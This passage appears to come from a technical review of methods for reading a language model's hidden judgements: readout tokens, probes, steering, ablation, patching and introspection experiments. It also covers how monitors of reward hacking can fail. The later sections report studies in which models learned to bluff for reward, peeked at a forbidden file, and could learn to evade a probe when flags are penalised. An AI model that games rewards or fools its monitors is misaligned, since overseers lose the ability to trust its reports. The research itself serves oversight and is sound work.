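The subtraction works only if s is the same in both rows, which there is little reason to expect. Suppose Gemma's answers follow the bias in a prompt more often than Qwen's do. The prompt then predicts the label better in Gemma's data, so an adapter trained on that data learns to rely on the prompt more and loses more points from the swap. The whole 4.7 points could arise this way without any access to internal states. Training Qwen to review both sets of answers would test this. If Qwen also lost about 9 points on Gemma's answers and 4.5 on its own, the difference would come from the data.

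Two adapters that start from different accuracies can also lose different numbers of percentage points from the same loss of information. On the bell-curve assumption, accuracy is Φ(d′/2). If a swap lowers d′ from 2.0 to 1.4, accuracy drops by 8.3 points, from 84.1% to 75.8%. If it lowers d′ by the same amount from 4.0 to 3.4, accuracy drops by only 2.2 points.

Chance could also account for much of the gap, depending on the size of the test. The 4.7-point gap is calculated from four measured accuracies. If these are near 90% and their errors are independent, each condition needs about 630 examples for the gap's 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. Differences between training runs would widen the interval.

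The estimate could also be too low. If the text and the model's reasoning usually support the same verdict, an adapter that loses one can rely on the other, so the swap understates how much it used both. The experiment is a sensible start, but without the crossed comparison, its result is consistent with the adapter having substantial access to the model's reasoning or none at all.

### A stored judgement or knowledge applied on rereading

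A model may give a verdict that no outsider could match by rereading its answer and applying something it knows about itself, rather than by reporting what it judged while answering.

If the conversation is unaltered, you can't tell from the verdict alone whether it came from a judgement already held in the activations or from rereading the text. A model with the same weights that rereads the same tokens computes the same hidden states, apart from rounding, and so recreates any judgement they held. The two can be told apart only when the reviewer's weights differ from the writer's, as with an unmasked adapter, or when the reviewer can't see something that shaped the answer.

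Developers could use this to build a test. They let the model answer under the kind prompt, then have the reviewer give a verdict with access to the stored vectors for the answer's tokens but not to the prompt itself. They then recompute the vectors for the same answer under the neutral prompt and get a second verdict. Because the answer's text is the same both times, a changed verdict must come from the answer's hidden states. That would still not prove that the states held a judgement, because they may also carry traces of the prompt's wording, and the reviewer could base its verdict on those.

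Knowledge in a model's weights is easier to demonstrate. In a study by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues consider the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, GPT-4o learned to make choices for 100 invented people. Each choice followed five random preference weights, such as how much a person cares about refrigerator noise, and the training data never stated them. In a fresh conversation, the model's reports of the preference weights correlated at 0.54 with those that drove its choices. For the original GPT-4o, which had not learned the preferences, the correlation was only 0.10. The fresh conversation contained no earlier decision whose hidden states the model could have used, so the information must have come from the model's own weights.

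In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and followed it through training. At an early checkpoint, the model's choices already correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained on reports. A model can therefore act on information long before it can report it. Over the same period, the preferences moved to earlier layers, where the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words may be able to use them.

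Atkinson and colleagues also distinguish an accurate report from a *grounded* one, which arises from the same process as the behaviour it describes. They scored how much each part of a small adapter contributed to choices and to reports. The two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.34 in models with accurate reports, compared with 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. This is evidence that accurate reports and choices draw partly on the same stored knowledge, but it doesn't show that either kind of report describes a particular decision.

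The split-personality adapter can list the model's habits in an empty conversation, so its flags could also come from knowing those habits. A model that knows it tends to add population figures can find them in any text. Developers could check by giving the adapter answers in which a different model happened to add the same figures. If the adapter claims these as its own exploits, it is matching the text against a known habit. That may be enough to detect the habit, but not to find out whether the model knew, in a given case, that it was doing something wrong.

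### A monitor's reasoning and its decoded activations

Written reasoning is another baseline for any method meant to reveal unstated knowledge. In July 2026, researchers used this baseline in a study of monitors, which are models that read records of another model's work and judge whether that model exploited a flaw in its task. They compared the YES/NO verdicts of three monitors, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, against each monitor's written reasoning, a probe on its activations, and descriptions of its activations from natural language autoencoders. A word-count classifier trained on labelled cases turned the descriptions into verdicts.

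Descriptions from eight evenly spaced points in the record improved on the stated verdict in only one of three collections. At most points, the monitor's activations represented local details such as the format of a command's output, and the descriptions were nearly the same for an exploit and an honest solution. Descriptions from the position where the monitor answered a follow-up question, such as "Did the agent reward-hack?", beat the stated verdict in most of the tests. So the monitors' activations contained some information that their verdicts left out.

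But the probe and the monitor's written reasoning both recovered more of it than the descriptions did. The descriptions caught some exploits that the reasoning missed, which could justify using both. Developers who can let a monitor reason before its verdict should try that first, though this stops working if a model learns to omit incriminating content from its written reasoning.

A different model had done the work, so these findings concern only what the monitor understood from the record. They show that the monitor used the text poorly, not that it had access to the other model's state. The researchers' comparison also lacked a word-count classifier trained on the records, which would have shown how much an outsider could learn from them without a monitor.

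### When bad answers are rare

Tests usually contain as many bad answers as good ones, but real use doesn't. The best split-personality adapter caught 96.6% of bad answers and wrongly flagged 4.7% of good ones. Suppose it reviews 10,000 answers of which 100 are bad. It flags about 97 of the bad answers and 465 of the 9,900 good ones, so only about 17% of its 562 flags are right. In general, if π is the share of bad answers, t the share of them that the token catches and f the share of good answers it flags, the share of flags that are right is

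πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

| Share of answers that are bad | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

If one answer in a hundred were bad, flags from the untrained Llama that read the same answers as an outsider would be right more often than the adapter's. It caught only 46.1% of bad answers but wrongly flagged just 1.7% of good ones, so about 21% of its flags would be right. But if the adapter's threshold were raised until it also flagged 1.7% of good answers, the bell-curve assumption suggests that it would still catch about 92% of the bad ones, and 35% of its flags would be right. Comparing the methods at their own thresholds would therefore have misled developers about which is the better detector, as in the harm study.

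A stricter threshold can make the flags more useful. Under the same assumption, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give a catch rate of about 66%, and 87% of flags would be right. These figures depend on the far tail of the distribution, where the bell curve is least reliable, so developers would have to measure the false-alarm rate directly. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 good answers with no false alarms. Dietz and colleagues measured the adapter's catch and false-alarm rates on 1,000 to 2,000 answers per condition.

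## Changing the activations to see whether the verdict follows

A token that beats every text-only baseline probably draws on the model's internal state, but not necessarily on the part that developers want it to report. A more direct test is to change the internal state while keeping the text fixed, and check whether the verdict changes too. Suppose the token is FAIL for a flattering essay review because the model noticed a contradiction in the essay and didn't mention it. If researchers erase the evidence that the model noticed it from the activations, the token should change to PASS.

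### Steering, ablation and patching

Researchers can change a hidden state h at one layer and position in three main ways. Two of these, steering and ablation, usually start from a unit vector v that seems to carry the judgement, such as the rescaled weights of a linear probe.

- *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction, so h becomes h + αv. The remaining layers run as usual, and researchers compare the output margin with the one from an unchanged run. They try several strengths α, some of them negative, because a verdict that depends on v should move both ways.
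- *Ablation* removes the component along the direction, so h becomes h − (h · v)v. A variant called mean ablation replaces the whole state with its average over many cases, so it no longer distinguishes one case from another.
- *Patching* copies a state from another run. The researchers save the state while the model processes case A, then paste it into the same layer and position while the model processes case B. This needs no direction, and the pasted state is one that the model really produces.

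With h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the component along v is 2. Steering with α = 1 gives (2.6, 1.8). Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), whose component along v is zero.

A verdict can change for reasons unrelated to the judgement, so researchers need controls:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A random direction of the same length | Any disturbance of that size changes the verdict |
| A direction fitted to shuffled labels | The fitting method produces influential directions from any labels |
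| A sham run, in which nothing changes | The model reports a change every time someone asks |
| An unrelated yes/no question | The edit makes every answer more likely to be yes |
| The same edit at a neighbouring token | The position doesn't matter |
| A swap between two cases with the same verdict | Activations from another text disturb the model in general |

These controls do not help at the last layer. There the margin between two readout tokens is (u_A − u_B) · h, so steering changes it by α(u_A − u_B) · v, whatever the state represents. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction. Steering along u_A − u_B will therefore move the margin about 64 times as far as steering along a random direction, whether or not the activations hold a judgement. Developers have to intervene at an earlier layer instead, and preferably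 on the tokens of the answer, before the trigger.

### A confidence judgement stored before the question

Stated confidence is a useful test case because the model might evaluate its answer only when someone asks, or it might do so beforehand and store the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested both possibilities on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (March 2026). They gave the model a trivia question with its own earlier answer, then asked for a confidence rating. They focused on the activations at the line break right after the answer. These can't reflect the request for a rating, because the request comes later in the text and each position can only use what comes before it.

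| Intervention | Line break after the answer | Colon just before the rating | Token after the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards high or low confidence | Moves the rating, most at layers 21–25 | Moves the rating, most at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Corrupting the answer, then restoring one state | Partly restores the rating, most at layer 25 | Almost fully restores it, after layer 30 | No effect |
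| Mean ablation | Partly disrupts the rating | Partly disrupts the rating | No effect |
| Pasting in the state from another question | Rating moves towards the other question's | The same, at later layers | No effect |

In the last and most informative intervention, the researchers pasted the state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. Control swaps between two high-confidence questions caused some general disturbance, but swaps between different confidence levels shifted the rating further, and in the expected direction. So the state at the line break carries information about confidence as well as the content of the answer.

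Kumaran and colleagues then traced how information reaches the rating by blocking attention between positions. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed up to 21%. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, at earlier layers. The model therefore seems to evaluate the answer at the line break and retrieve the result at the colon in later layers.

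The second effect appeared only with a short prompt. When more than a hundred tokens of instructions separated the line break from the colon, blocking the direct route had no effect, presumably because the information also travelled through the tokens in between. So if blocking a single route has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a state.

The stored evaluation also reflects more than how probable the answer's words were. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the state at the line break explained 38%. A probe could read confidence and correctness at many other positions, including ones where steering had no effect. Relying on the probe alone would therefore have identified positions that play no part in the report.

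This result is encouraging for readout tokens because it shows that a judgement of the answer can exist before anyone asks for it. The experiment doesn't show that a model must have written the answer to form this judgement. Gemma may evaluate someone else's answer in the same way.

### Steering the judgement of an answer

Asking for a judgement still seems to make correctness easier to read from the activations. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) had models judge whether a proposed answer was correct. They used a linear readout, the difference between the average hidden state for correct answers and the average for incorrect ones. Its AUROC was 0.741 at the last token of the proposed answer, 0.812 after the question "Is the proposed answer correct?", and 0.818 just before the verdict. The AUROC rose after the question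 in all 14 combinations of model and dataset.

Some of this rise may be due to the token position used for each reading. The early reading comes from the last token of the answer, and in Gemma the evaluation gathered at the next token. But if the question prompts further computation, a reading taken after it will partly reflect what the model has just computed.

Jang and colleagues also steered along the readout direction at a middle layer. Each unit of steering raised the margin for "correct" by 2.39 logits when the answers were Yes and No. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels had essentially no effect. When A meant correct and B meant incorrect, the shift was 1.30 logits, and when the meanings were swapped it was 0.46.

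The letters make it possible to separate two effects. Suppose steering has one effect, a, that favours whichever answer means "correct", and another, b, that favours the letter A. If the two add up, then

a + b = 1.30 and a − b = 0.46, so a = 0.88 and b = 0.42

By this rough calculation, about two thirds of the 1.30-logit effect depends on what the letters mean, and the rest is a push towards one letter regardless of its meaning. If the test had used only one assignment of letters, the whole effect would have been mistaken for judgement.

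Changes in the instruction can also mislead the readout itself. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the AUROC of the readout fitted on the ordinary question fell to 0.650. To repair it, the researchers compared the hidden states for the same answer under different instructions. The differences lay mostly in a few directions, typically eight, which describe how the model has to express a judgement. Finding them takes no labels. If the columns of E are these directions and w is the readout, the corrected readout is

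w′ = w − EEᵀw

which keeps only the part of w at right angles to them. It scored 0.802 on the negated question, against 0.805 for a readout fitted to that question directly. On negated questions about safety, the correction raised AUROC from 0.480 to 0.891. These corrections change the probe and leave the model alone, so they show that the judgement remains readable, while the steering shows that the direction influences the verdict.

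However, the readout isn't specific to the model's own answers. When the researchers fitted it on those answers and applied it to another model's, its AUROC was within 0.009 of that of a readout fitted on the other model's answers. It therefore reflects a judgement of the answer rather than a memory of having written it. A token trained to report correctness could pass every steering test even if a second model of similar ability could judge the answers equally well.

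### Influence is not the same as use

Changing a model's activations along a direction can change its verdict even if that direction plays almost no part in the verdict when researchers leave the activations alone. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, September 2026), a study of models used as graders, therefore separates three claims: that information about the right verdict is *decodable* from the activations, that changing the activations *influences* the verdict, and that the grader *used* that information to reach its verdict. The study presents evidence for the first two claims and does not make the third.

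Their evidence that judgements can be decoded from activations comes from pairs of answers written so that the worse one looks better. Fifty graders gave the right verdict 45.6% of the time, while probes on their activations were right 84.6% of the time. Much of the probes' success could come from length, since always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes were still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels.

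When the researchers patched activations in 41 graders, they could first flip the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the network. The logit lens, which applies the model's output vectors to the middle layers, revealed the verdict only at about 91%. In 34 of the 39 graders with both measurements, patching could flip the verdict at an earlier layer than the logit lens revealed it. A readout at a late layer can therefore miss the point where the verdict becomes changeable. But the depth of that point didn't predict how much a probe improved on the grader's verdict (the correlation was 0.06).

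Steering along v can flip a model's verdicts even when the model makes little use of v on ordinary text. Suppose steering changes the margin by 2 logits per unit, so a push of 3 units moves it by 6 and flips most verdicts. Suppose also that on ordinary text, good and bad answers differ by only 0.05 units along v. That difference contributes 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 logits. If the margins of good and bad answers differ by 4 logits, v accounts for 2.5% of the gap, and the model must reach its verdicts mostly by other means.

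Researchers can get closer to use by making the edit as large as the natural difference. They take two real cases, A and B, and exchange only the component along v:

h_B becomes h_B + [(h_A − h_B) · v]v

If this carries over most of the difference in verdict, the direction affects the verdict at the values it takes in practice. Estimates that need less compute are no substitute for intervening. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a correlation of only 0.31 between a common method's estimates of which components matter and the effect of removing those components.

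Training can make a model use information that it already represents but that has no influence on its output. *Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, ICML 2026) studied moral verdicts that change when the same event is described differently. In a model trained only to predict text, a linear probe could already read the framing, but the framing had no causal effect on the model's judgement. After instruction tuning, the same representation did affect the judgement, and it was 8.4 times better aligned with the direction that determines the verdict. Fine-tuning a readout token could connect a latent judgement to the output in the same way. Training can also connect the wrong information, as it did here, since few developers would want moral verdicts to depend on phrasing.

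Researchers may also mislabel a direction. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's first answers were correct, then applied the frozen probe as the user replied. The probe's score rose when a wrong answer became right, but also when a wrong answer stayed wrong after the user asked again, so it seemed to track whether an answer would persist. In the same conversations, the model's stated confidence fell with each turn, while the probability of the answer's words often rose. The probe result did not hold up on new questions for four other models, and Tran did no steering. Still, a developer who steered along such a direction and saw the verdict change might wrongly conclude that the token reports whether an answer is true, when it reports whether the answer will persist.

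### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out when a model's description of its own state counts as introspective. Applied to a readout token, the criteria ask for different kinds of evidence:

| Criterion | What it requires | What it means for a readout token |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | The verdict matches the model's judgement, even where that judgement is wrong |
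| Grounding | The description depends on the state and would change with it | Editing the judgement changes the verdict while the text stays fixed |
| Internality | The influence doesn't pass through words the model has already written | The verdict doesn't come from rereading the answer or a written review |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in this state before reporting it | The model represents "I noticed the flaw and left it out", not only the flaw |

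A model can meet the first criterion without the second. If it describes itself as a neural network because it learned to from its training data, the description is accurate but doesn't depend on inspecting the network. A token that predicts a labeller's verdict has the same fault.

Internality is hard to establish for tokens that come after an answer, because the model can always reread the answer. It is even harder to establish for a flag that follows a written review, as in split-personality training, because the flag may depend only on the review. Developers can avoid the second problem by testing a version that produces the flag without a review.

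Lindsey illustrates the fourth criterion with a model whose activations push it towards the word "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model may answer "I am thinking about love" because that word has become likely. The report is accurate and grounded, but the model had not recognised anything about its state before it spoke. A readout token on a frozen model works in much the same way, translating one hidden state directly into a word, so it would fail this criterion. A faithful verdict doesn't have to meet it. None of the criteria requires the report to be more accurate than an outsider's guess, which Song and colleagues consider essential.

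### Injected concepts

Lindsey tested whether Claude models could report concepts that he had injected into their activations. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", he recorded the activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations, asked whether it noticed anything, and injected the vector while it processed the question and replied. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection, named the concept and did so before mentioning the concept for any other reason.

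Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. The same vectors did not produce more yes answers when injected during unrelated questions that the model would normally answer with no. Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials.

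The model did not detect weak injections. When the injection was strong, it talked about dust, for example, instead of reporting a thought about dust. At intermediate strengths, it sometimes denied an injection but showed its effect in the same reply, as when it added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what a readout token has to do. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector into the activations from before the reply, the model said it had intended the word. The transcript was the same in both cases, so the judgement about a past answer must have depended on earlier internal states. The effect varied across models and was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

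### Sham interventions and the nine-sentence test

Smaller open models did much worse in a stricter experiment. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on standard benchmark questions, then asked the models whether their computation had changed. He compared their reports with sham runs, random edits, and a copy of the model that saw only the visible text. Over 11,216 pairs of real and sham runs, the reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The data rule out an advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points.

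A random edit usually does less damage than an edit of the same length along a meaningful direction, so matching the edits by length makes the meaningful direction look special. Ferrara proposes matching the edits by their effect on the model's output instead, though he fully achieved this for only one model.

The activations did contain the information. Linear probes detected the edits with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, and made no errors on new cases when they read later layers. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the yes/no answer never varied, but the model's stated confidence tended to be lower after a real edit (AUROC 0.647). So a graded score, like the output margin, can contain information that the yes/no answer doesn't.

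Ferrara closed the gap by fine-tuning an adapter on 400 edited and 400 sham runs. The adapter then correctly classified all 100 edits along new directions and all 100 new sham runs. This is good evidence that a model can learn to report an internal event, but it doesn't show that the adapter recognises particular states, because the adapter could score perfectly by detecting a single trace common to all such edits.

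A separate worry is that an edit may push the answer towards "something changed" without any part of the model registering the change. Ferrara proposes to measure this by making the edit weaker and weaker. Let m̄ be the average advantage of real over sham runs in the rate of reported changes, and m₀ the advantage that remains as the edit's effect on the output approaches zero. The share due to direct pushing is then

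λ = 1 − m₀/m̄

If the average advantage is 30 percentage points and 12 remain as the dose approaches zero, λ is 18/30, or 0.6. For a readout token, this share would show how much a steering result depends on edits large enough to distort the output anyway.

Rubin and colleagues compared a probe with the model's own reports throughout training. Their November 2026 test shows a model nine numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and adds a vector to the activations at one of them. The model is asked which sentence was altered, and the digit with the highest logit counts as its answer. A general bias towards yes therefore can't raise its score, and guessing is right one time in nine. On the same trials, a linear probe reads the activations at the position where the model will answer.

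| 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe was almost perfect while the model's reports were still no better than guesses, and the model learned to report the location without any instruction tuning. The comparison isn't quite even, because the probe trained on 288 labelled trials and the model was given no examples. The result also depends on the injection layer, since the released model's accuracy was 37.7% when the vector was injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

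A probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time in a network that had not been trained. In separate random networks, with no question in the prompt, a probe reading a token 256 positions after the list was right 21.5% of the time, about twice the rate without an injection. An added vector leaves a trace that any network of this kind carries forward. A model that reports this trace may therefore be detecting something much cruder than a judgement about its own conduct.

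### Is this self-monitoring?

Those who see self-monitoring in these results can now cite evidence about parts of the mechanism. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions or at none. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't learn anything from its own reply. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy was below that level.

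Zou and colleagues patched the outputs of attention heads and found two groups. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" affect whether the model reports a change, and in a later layer, one or two "router heads" help select the position it reports. When the router heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the gate heads' from an injection at another, the model usually reported the router heads' position. Resetting the gate heads to their normal values suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried a location. So a model can hold the content of a report while another part of its computation blocks the report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a similar gate, and finds that detection is strongest after training as an assistant and that no single linear bias explains it.

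Singh and colleagues' objection that models may be detecting anomalies in general still applies. Zou and colleagues answer that detecting an internal anomaly is itself introspective if the report is grounded and internal and doesn't simply translate the change into an answer. The dispute is partly about what counts as "introspective", but how specific the detection is remains an empirical question. Zou and colleagues obtained their high scores under favourable conditions. For each model, they chose the layer and strength that worked best and kept the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately.

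Shiller (2026, 4 December) reviewed a year of this research in *LLM Introspection* and reran existing experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy". He thinks other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection in open models and generally undermine the case for it. For example, models may deny having mental states because of how they understand themselves as AIs, regardless of what they can detect. He considers the question unsettled. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine internally, and he thinks it is now up to researchers with that access to show that these models really differ.

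The conflicting results support his description. Open models scored at chance in Ferrara's experiment and far above it in the one with ten positions, and in OLMo changing the layer shifted accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Either side can therefore find a set-up that supports its view. Developers of readout tokens don't have to wait for the dispute to be settled, because they can train the ability they need. But success at detecting injected vectors, before or after training, is poor evidence about judgements that arise naturally.

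### A protocol for a trained token

A test of a trained token can combine these methods. In the flattering essay review, for example, a verdict of FAIL means that the model knowingly left out a flaw.

1. Choose answers from topics that were not in the training data and on which text-only baselines do badly. Record the margin between FAIL and PASS as well as the flag, since a change in the margin may not cross the threshold.
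2. Find a direction v for "noticed the flaw" in the hidden states at the answer's tokens, using labels from outside the token, such as those from paired instructions. A direction fitted to the token's own verdicts would capture whatever the token relies on, including shortcuts.
3. Swap the states behind the flattering answer between the kind prompt and the neutral one, with the prompt hidden from the reviewer. Do this first completely and then only along v, which should leave out most traces of the prompt's wording if v is specific to the judgement.
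4. Steer along v in both directions at the answer's tokens, at several strengths, and stop before the trigger. If the edit continued, it could change how the model reads the review instruction.
5. Ablate v and measure how far the token's AUROC falls towards that of the text-only baseline.
6. Repeat every step with random directions matched for their effect on the output, with directions fitted to shuffled labels and with an instruction to check for an unrelated fault. Swap the meanings of the two verdict tokens as well, if the model can follow such an instruction.
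7. Check that the same edits change something else that should depend on the judgement, such as how frankly the model answers a follow-up question about the essay.

The last step makes a negative result meaningful. Models store information in several places and can compensate for a missing component, so an edit that changes nothing at all may have been too weak. If the adapter is unmasked, developers have to make the edits while it is on, so the result applies to the adapted model and not to the states that produced the answer.

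Several outcomes would count against faithfulness:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The complete swap changes the follow-up answers but not the verdict | The token judges the text |
| The complete swap changes the verdict, but the swap along v does not | The token relies on something else in the states, such as traces of the prompt |
| Matched random directions change the verdict as much as v does | The token detects disturbances in general |
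| Verdicts on the unrelated fault change equally | The edit pushes every verdict towards FAIL |
| Only edits far larger than natural differences work | The direction can influence the verdict, but the model barely uses it |
| Ablating v changes the follow-up answers but not the token's AUROC | The token ranks answers by other information |

Developers should also decide in advance how small an effect they will treat as zero. Suppose the swap along v shifts the margin by an average of 0.05 logits over 200 answers, and the shifts have a standard deviation of 2 logits. The standard error is 2/√200, or 0.14, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the average shift is 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.14, or about 0.28 logits. If flagged and passed answers normally differ by 4 logits, v accounts for at most about 7% of that difference. With only 20 answers, the limit would be 0.79 logits, or about 20%, which is too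 high to rule out a modest dependence on v.

If a verdict token fails this test, further training may fix it. According to Rubin and colleagues, Tang and colleagues showed that a model can report an internal signal accurately by relying on other information that correlates with it, and that training on interventions reduces this reliance. Developers could therefore add training examples in which the text stays the same but the judgement in the activations is changed, and the target verdict is changed to match. They would then have to repeat the test with kinds of edit that were not used in training, because the model may only have learned to recognise the edits.

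## What further training of the model does to the readout

A readout token can pass every test on one version of a model and fail on the next, because developers fit it to the hidden states that one set of weights produces, and further training changes those weights. Training for an unrelated purpose may change the hidden states by accident. Training may also reward the model for a favourable verdict, and the model may then learn to obtain one without behaving any better.

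The effect of an accidental change is easy to write down for a token whose output vectors stay fixed. If an update turns the final hidden state h into h′, the margin becomes

u · h′ = u · h + u · (h′ − h)

If the last term is the same for every case, only the threshold is wrong, but if it varies, the ranking can be wrong too.

### A model that learned to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles that give some facts, some if-then rules and a goal. The model answers DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. The reward deliberately pays an amount b for DERIVABLE even without a valid proof, but pays r for UNDERIVABLE only if the list is correct. When the goal doesn't follow, DERIVABLE is therefore a bluff that always earns b. The honest answer earns r with probability p, the model's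 success rate at writing the list. Reinforcement learning tends to favour the bluff when

b > p · r

With b = 0.6, r = 0.62 and p = 0.77, for example, honesty earns 0.48 on average and bluffing earns 0.6. In ten runs below this threshold, the model ended up giving the honest answer on at most 1% of the underivable puzzles. (In six of them, a lottery with the same average payoff replaced the check on the list.)

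Before this training, the researchers had fitted a linear probe that distinguished the two kinds of puzzle with 99% accuracy. Applied unchanged to the ten collapsed models, it still ranked the puzzles with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but its scores had shifted. A score above zero means "derivable", and the underivable puzzles now averaged between +2 and +13, compared with −9 to −18 in the runs that stayed honest. With the old cutoff, the probe classified 55–98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, the same mistake the model was making in its answers. The old cutoff still gave 91–99.6% accuracy in the honest runs, so it failed in the collapsed models, where developers would have needed it. Anyone who looked only at the probe's yes/no verdicts might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth.

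A new cutoff would repair much of this, as with the misplaced thresholds of untrained models. On the bell-curve assumption, the best cutoff for the old probe would give 84% to 94% accuracy across the ten runs. A fresh probe reached 97.5% to 98.8%, so the direction had also moved somewhat. Developers should refit the threshold after every round of training and track AUROC alongside accuracy. Refitting is easy with a fixed test set, because developers know what share of its cases are positive. Setting the threshold to the median score of live traffic would be risky, since training may have changed how often the fault occurs.

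Keeping probes at several layers also helps. Bottman and Oblomkov chose layer 27 because the probe there was the most accurate before training, but a probe at layer 25 kept an AUROC of at least 0.99 in the same ten runs. On harder puzzles, where the original probe was only 90% accurate, its AUROC in the collapsed runs was 0.895 to 0.953. These results come from one small model on a synthetic task, and the probe read a fact about the puzzle, not a judgement about the model's own conduct.

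### Ordinary updates

Less dramatic training can damage the ranking more. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) applied fixed probes for four safety-related properties to two models after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning with adapters did so in 43–54% of cases and left about one in seven probes with an AUROC below 0.70. Probes for private information were the most fragile. Probes that separated unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes were the most stable, even though some of the fine-tuning targeted refusals. In a smaller check, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's replies and by 0.030 for those that read the prompts, which suggests that tokens that judge answers may also be vulnerable.

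Most of the information had moved rather than disappeared, since retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in the 42 cases that Duan examined. Developers can also repair the old probe without labels. They run the same texts through the old and new models, fit a map A from the new hidden states h′ to the old ones, and apply the old probe to Ah′. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though a case counted as repaired once it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also finds that fine-tuning for refusals harms probes far more than quantization does. However, heavier training doesn't always break a probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harmfulness probes trained on base models still work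 on reasoning models distilled from them.

Readouts that use an adapter may be more fragile than probes. An adapter Δ is trained to work with weights W, but after an update the model runs on W′ + Δ, a combination that nobody has trained. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) gives some evidence of this fragility. It tests predictors of whether a model still in its original training will answer questions correctly. On later checkpoints, the AUROC of a LoRA-based predictor fell from 0.67 to 0.56, while another design stayed near 0.75. Introspection adapters reduce the risk because they are trained on hundreds of fine-tuned copies of the model from the start.

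Activation decoders can also keep working on a changed model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* applied decoders for four models, without retraining them, to twelve fine-tuned copies of those models, each hiding a secret word. The decoders named the right word at 14–27% of positions. In prompts shared by all copies of a model, they named another copy's word at no more than 2.8% of positions. These results don't show how much fine-tuning the models reduced the decoders' accuracy, because the original models had no secret word for comparison.

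### When training rewards the verdict

Suppose 40% of a model's answers exploit flaws, the readout catches 90% of these exploits, and developers subtract a penalty from the reward for each flag. The model is then penalised on 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of its answers. It can halve this share by exploiting half as often, or by changing so that the readout catches only 45% of exploits. The second option lets it keep any reward the exploits bring.

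How easily training finds the second option depends on how the score enters the update. Let s(y) be the readout's score for an answer y, and π(y) the probability that the model writes y. The gradient of the average score has two parts:

∇E[s] = E[s(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)]

The first part changes which answers the model writes. The second changes the activations behind an answer, and so its score, without changing its words. Both parts apply if developers let the gradient pass through the readout, but only the first applies if they treat the score as a plain number, like any other reward.

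Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compared training with and without passing the gradient through the probe. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles and told it not to open a file that contained the target number. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting the probe's score from the reward almost eliminated the peeking with either method, and the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. The probe's accuracy on attempts recorded before training fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when the gradient passed through it, but only to 0.87–0.90 when it didn't. Newly trained probes scored at least 0.97 in both cases.

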